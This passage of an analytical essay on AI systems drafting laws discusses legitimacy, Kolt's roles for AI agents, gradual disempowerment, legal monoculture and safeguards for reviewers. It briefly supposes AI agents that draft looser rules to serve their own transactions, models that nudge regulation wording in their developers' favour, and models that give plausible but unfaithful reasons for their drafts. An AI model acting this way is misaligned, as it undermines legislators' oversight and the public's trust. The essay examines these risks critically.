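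The remaining premise, the third, is true in some cases but not others. San Francisco's supervisors argued about an AI-assisted ordinance for weeks and restored several of the reports it would have abolished. A minister who signs ten amendments in a morning has done very little of what Avery thinks law needs. The experiments on reviewers suggest that this kind of quick approval is a serious risk, but it isn't an unavoidable result of using AI. Avery seems to be right that accuracy can't fix the problem, because even a flawless amendment can contain a choice that no person made.

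### Authority from the vote

The obvious reply to Avery is that authority comes from enactment. A bill becomes law because authorised people pass it, whoever drafted it. Unelected staff have long drafted statutes, and the lawyers in the House drafting office prepare far more bills than any member could write. If their drafting doesn't make a statute less legitimate, the reply goes, a chatbot's doesn't either.

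Avery considers a version of this in which AI is a subordinate tool, like a law clerk. He replies that in his experiments the ruling lost authority even when AI only did the research. But that finding is about what the public thinks and doesn't show that the vote failed to confer authority. He also discusses the legal positivist's point that a text is valid if it went through the right procedure, and says this explains validity but leaves open whether the text is legitimate.

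If Congress passes a version of the wheelchair-ramp bill that says "deduction", the law gives a deduction, and a court will enforce it even if every member wanted a grant. The enactment reply is right about that. But if the word came from a chatbot and nobody asked about households that owe no income tax, Congress used its authority without any person deciding that those households should get nothing.

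A human drafter might have made the same mistake, but she might also have asked what the member wanted before writing the bill. The member can ask her later why she wrote "deduction", and if she says a colleague told her to, the member learns where the word came from. A model asked the same question will give a plausible reason that may have had nothing to do with why it wrote the word. The drafter can also lose her job, as an adviser in Estonia did after the gambling-tax mistake.

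Legislators already vote for bills they haven't read, and nobody thinks the annual defence bill is void because few members can follow all of it. Members rely on a committee, the committee relies on its staff, and someone at the end of that chain knows what each clause does and why it is there. A member who can't follow the text can find that person. The enactment reply therefore holds in these cases, though the arrangement is not ideal.

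Human approval does much less to keep authority with humans when nobody can explain the law's choices. Suppose a model drafts 300 pages on building safety, a second model summarises them for the committee, and each member asks a third what the bill would do in her district. Everyone has approved something, but nobody can say why clause 212 exempts buildings under 11 metres. The law is valid, and people could still repeal it. But if a fire kills someone in a 10-metre building, ministers and members will be able to say that they voted for the exemption but not why it exists. A parliament could guard against this by requiring a named person for each part of a bill who can explain its choices without asking the software.

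Some AI influence on a decision is hidden from the person who approves it. In *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, written for the watchdog AlgorithmWatch, Marsh (2026) examines what happens when officials consult chatbots. If an aide asks a chatbot for three ways to reduce fires and takes the best one to her minister, the minister will see the aide's proposal. The minister won't know about the options it left out, and probably won't know that the aide used a chatbot.

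### Kolt's three roles for AI agents

*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) is about AI agents that generally outperform humans and work with little supervision. Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, treats their arrival as a possibility worth preparing for and expects them to take on three roles.

AI agents would be subjects of law in practice, though not formally. Kolt imagines a start-up founder who uses several agents to do market research, design a product and write a pitch to investors. One may break a website's terms while collecting data, and another may exaggerate the company's prospects. A human who did the same might be committing a legal wrong, but the agents aren't legal persons, and it's hard to hold the founder responsible for everything they did.

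AI agents would also be consumers of law, using it to get things done. The research agent might sign a contract for data and demand a refund if the data never arrives. Agents would produce and enforce law too, by drafting statutes, interpreting contracts or deciding which violations to pursue. Kolt counts Porto Alegre's ordinance and the UAE's plan as early signs of this role.

An agent with more than one role could have a conflict of interest. Kolt's example is an agent that helps write rules on cryptocurrency and also makes payments online. It might draft looser rules because they would remove obstacles to its own transactions. A human official with a similar stake would normally have to declare it.

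Kolt also expects problems for the rule of law. Agents could produce rules faster than people can learn them, write opinions that nobody can follow, or set standards of care that no human could meet. Rules that adapt to each situation in real time would lack the generality and publicity that law needs, and he would call them arbitrary power. This objection would count against Casey and Niblett's microdirectives in their full form, but much less against a speed limit that varies within a published range and applies to everyone on the road.

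Kolt worries most about outcomes that nobody decides on. Law shapes how AI agents behave, the agents help to write the next laws, and those laws shape the next agents. He calls this coevolution and thinks it could go well, but it could also gradually disempower people. He quotes Jan Kulveit and colleagues, who fear that the legal system will become too hard to understand for humans to really take part in it.

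A ministry could lose authority through a series of sensible steps, even if a human approves each one. In a hypothetical case, it first uses AI to sort public comments because there are too many to read. Two years later, AI writes the first drafts of regulations, since it has already sorted the comments, and the ministry stops replacing lawyers who retire. Then the minister gets an AI adviser because the drafts arrive faster than she can read them. She approves each of these changes and every draft, and could reverse any of them. But after ten years, nobody at the ministry has ever written a regulation from scratch. Rejecting a draft is a real option only if someone else can write another, and by then she can only ask the same software to try again.

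Kolt compares AI agents with corporations, which the law created and which then grew powerful enough to shape it. The comparison can also be reassuring, because legislatures still tax and fine corporations after well over a century of corporate lobbying. But corporations consist of people, who can go to prison and sometimes leak documents. Nobody knows yet what would provide similar checks on AI agents.

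The evidence for gradual disempowerment in lawmaking is still thin. In San Francisco, Supervisor Melgar used a chatbot to understand the bill she voted against, so AI if anything helped her object. Kolt's argument is a better reason to watch for certain changes, such as a drafting office that no longer trains drafters, than to expect that people will lose control.

### Many countries, few models

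A few companies make the best models, so drafting tools in different countries are likely to run on the same ones. Kolt warns of a "legal monoculture", in which the values and quirks of these models spread through the statutes, judgments and enforcement of many places.

Suppose 40 countries each draft a law on electric scooters, and any drafter has a 5% chance of leaving in a certain loophole. If the countries use 40 independent drafters, about two laws will have the loophole, and those countries can copy the wording of the others. If all 40 use one model that tends to make the same choice each time, there is a 5% chance that every country has the loophole. The expected number of bad laws is still two, but if every law has the loophole, no country has a better law to copy or an accident record from a place without it.

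If forty parliaments each ask a chatbot for a scooter law, they may end up with similar laws while each believes it wrote its own. Countries have long borrowed one another's laws, and the Uniform Law Commission exists to make US state laws more alike. But a state that adopts a model code knows it is doing so and can read the commission's text beforehand.

When AI agents drafted constitutions, priorities differed between models. Using several models would help if their faults differ too. But two models may share training data and blind spots, so comparing their drafts doesn't replace asking people who ride scooters.

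The public also uses the same models to write. Science News raises the possibility that large numbers of people using one biased model could shift a whole population's view of a policy. If the same model is used to draft a law and to write letters supporting it, an official may mistake the agreement between the law and the letters for public consent.

### Drafting rules for the companies that made the model

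Legislators already use AI to write rules for AI. Avery describes a Massachusetts state senator who introduced a bill to regulate generative models after using one to help draft it. The senator didn't hide this. But if models' drafts favour their developers even slightly, the developers would gain influence over their own regulation in a way that doesn't look like lobbying.

The favour could be as small as one word. Say a bill requires AI companies to report "incidents" within 72 hours, and the drafting model suggests "confirmed incidents" for clarity. A reviewer would probably accept that as a sensible edit. But if a company has 200 suspected incidents a year and confirms 20, the regulator would hear about only those 20, and the company would decide which ones to confirm. A lobbyist might propose the same change, but the legislator would know who was paying the lobbyist.

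Kolt gives no example of a model that has skewed a statute in its developer's favour. The closest case he describes is Anthropic's "constitution" for Claude, which guides how the model behaves. It lists several Claude models among its authors, and they wrote first drafts of some passages. The constitution isn't a law, and Anthropic invited the models to contribute, but it shows AI systems helping to write rules that bind them.

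A bias wouldn't have to be deliberate. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) point out that companies write most of the policies that steer their models, often with little public input. They propose using law to guide AI systems instead, because in democracies it ideally comes from open and accountable processes. That is a good reason to prefer law to company policy, but the advantage shrinks as more of the law comes from the models, because the companies' choices would then help shape the standard meant to correct them.

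A legislature could protect itself with little extra work by having people draft the few bills that regulate AI developers. Having a rival developer's model draft them would protect it less, since every developer would prefer to report fewer incidents.

### Matching safeguards to failures

Reviewers could write down what they want before they see the AI's draft. This addresses the failure Bhat describes, in which people spend their effort judging suggestions instead of thinking of their own. It also looks more promising than a warning label, since warnings failed in the 2026 writing study. The British judge Colin Birss, who put a paragraph from ChatGPT into a judgment, said he already knew the answer and had been about to write the same thing. Unlike an official who asks for a draft because she doesn't know the answer, he could check the paragraph against his own.

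Writing down a view before seeing the software's proposal takes time, and a reviewer who has committed herself to a view may defend it against a better draft. She doesn't need to write a full amendment, though. For the report on flammable goods, two sentences would be enough: "The fire service should get these reports. Small shops should be exempt." If the software then proposes a repeal, the disagreement is plain. Reviewers can't realistically do this for a thousand sections in two weeks, which is a good reason not to review so many so quickly.

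Requiring reviewers to record their reasons discourages approval without thought and gives a court something to examine. This only works if the reviewers write the reasons themselves. SweetREX can expand a single sentence into pages of justification that nobody at HUD has considered, and Röttger and colleagues found that AI writing persuaded readers more when it distorted more. Three plain sentences from an official are therefore better evidence of a human decision than a polished memo. A rule against using AI to write the reasons would be hard to enforce, but a committee could ask the official to explain them aloud.

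Requiring equal effort to accept and reject a suggestion addresses forms that push people towards one answer. SweetREX's form pushes people towards deletion by asking for a paragraph to keep a rule but only a word to delete it. Even gentle pushes affect officials. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. Adding a suggested completion date to a case raised the share finished on time by about four percentage points, while having an algorithm assign cases instead of managers lowered it by five points. The dates helped there, but a "suggested: delete" on a spreadsheet could influence people just as easily.

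Requiring equal effort to keep or delete a rule is a sensible minimum, but it is sometimes not enough. Wrongly deleting a rule usually does more harm than wrongly keeping one, so a government might reasonably require more work before a deletion. It should make that choice openly and base it on what could go wrong. Equal effort also doesn't stop a reviewer from picking the software's answer every time.

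Expiry dates address mistakes that everyone missed at the time of approval, and the slow drift that worries Kolt. But if a city puts a five-year limit on 2,000 provisions, its council has to renew 400 a year, or ten at each of 40 meetings. Members will soon renew them in bulk, perhaps using a list that AI prepared. It would be better to let AI's permission to draft ordinances expire instead of the laws. Every three years the council would have to vote on whether to renew that permission, after the staff had written a few ordinances without AI to test whether they still can.

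A right to challenge a decision addresses harm to a particular person and, unlike the other safeguards, doesn't depend on a careful reviewer. The trader whose flooded office doesn't count as an excuse under the rule has a strong reason to read it closely. To challenge the result, she needs to know that software applied the rule to her, and she needs to reach a person who can change the result and won't just run the same model again.

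Kolt warns that near-perfect enforcement could punish people before they can contest a law. A government could reduce this risk by suspending a penalty while someone challenges it, except where delay would endanger others. Successful challenges should also count as evidence against the rule itself. For example, if 60 traders in a year successfully contest the same fee, the ministry should have to reopen the provision, whatever the model forecast when the minister approved it.
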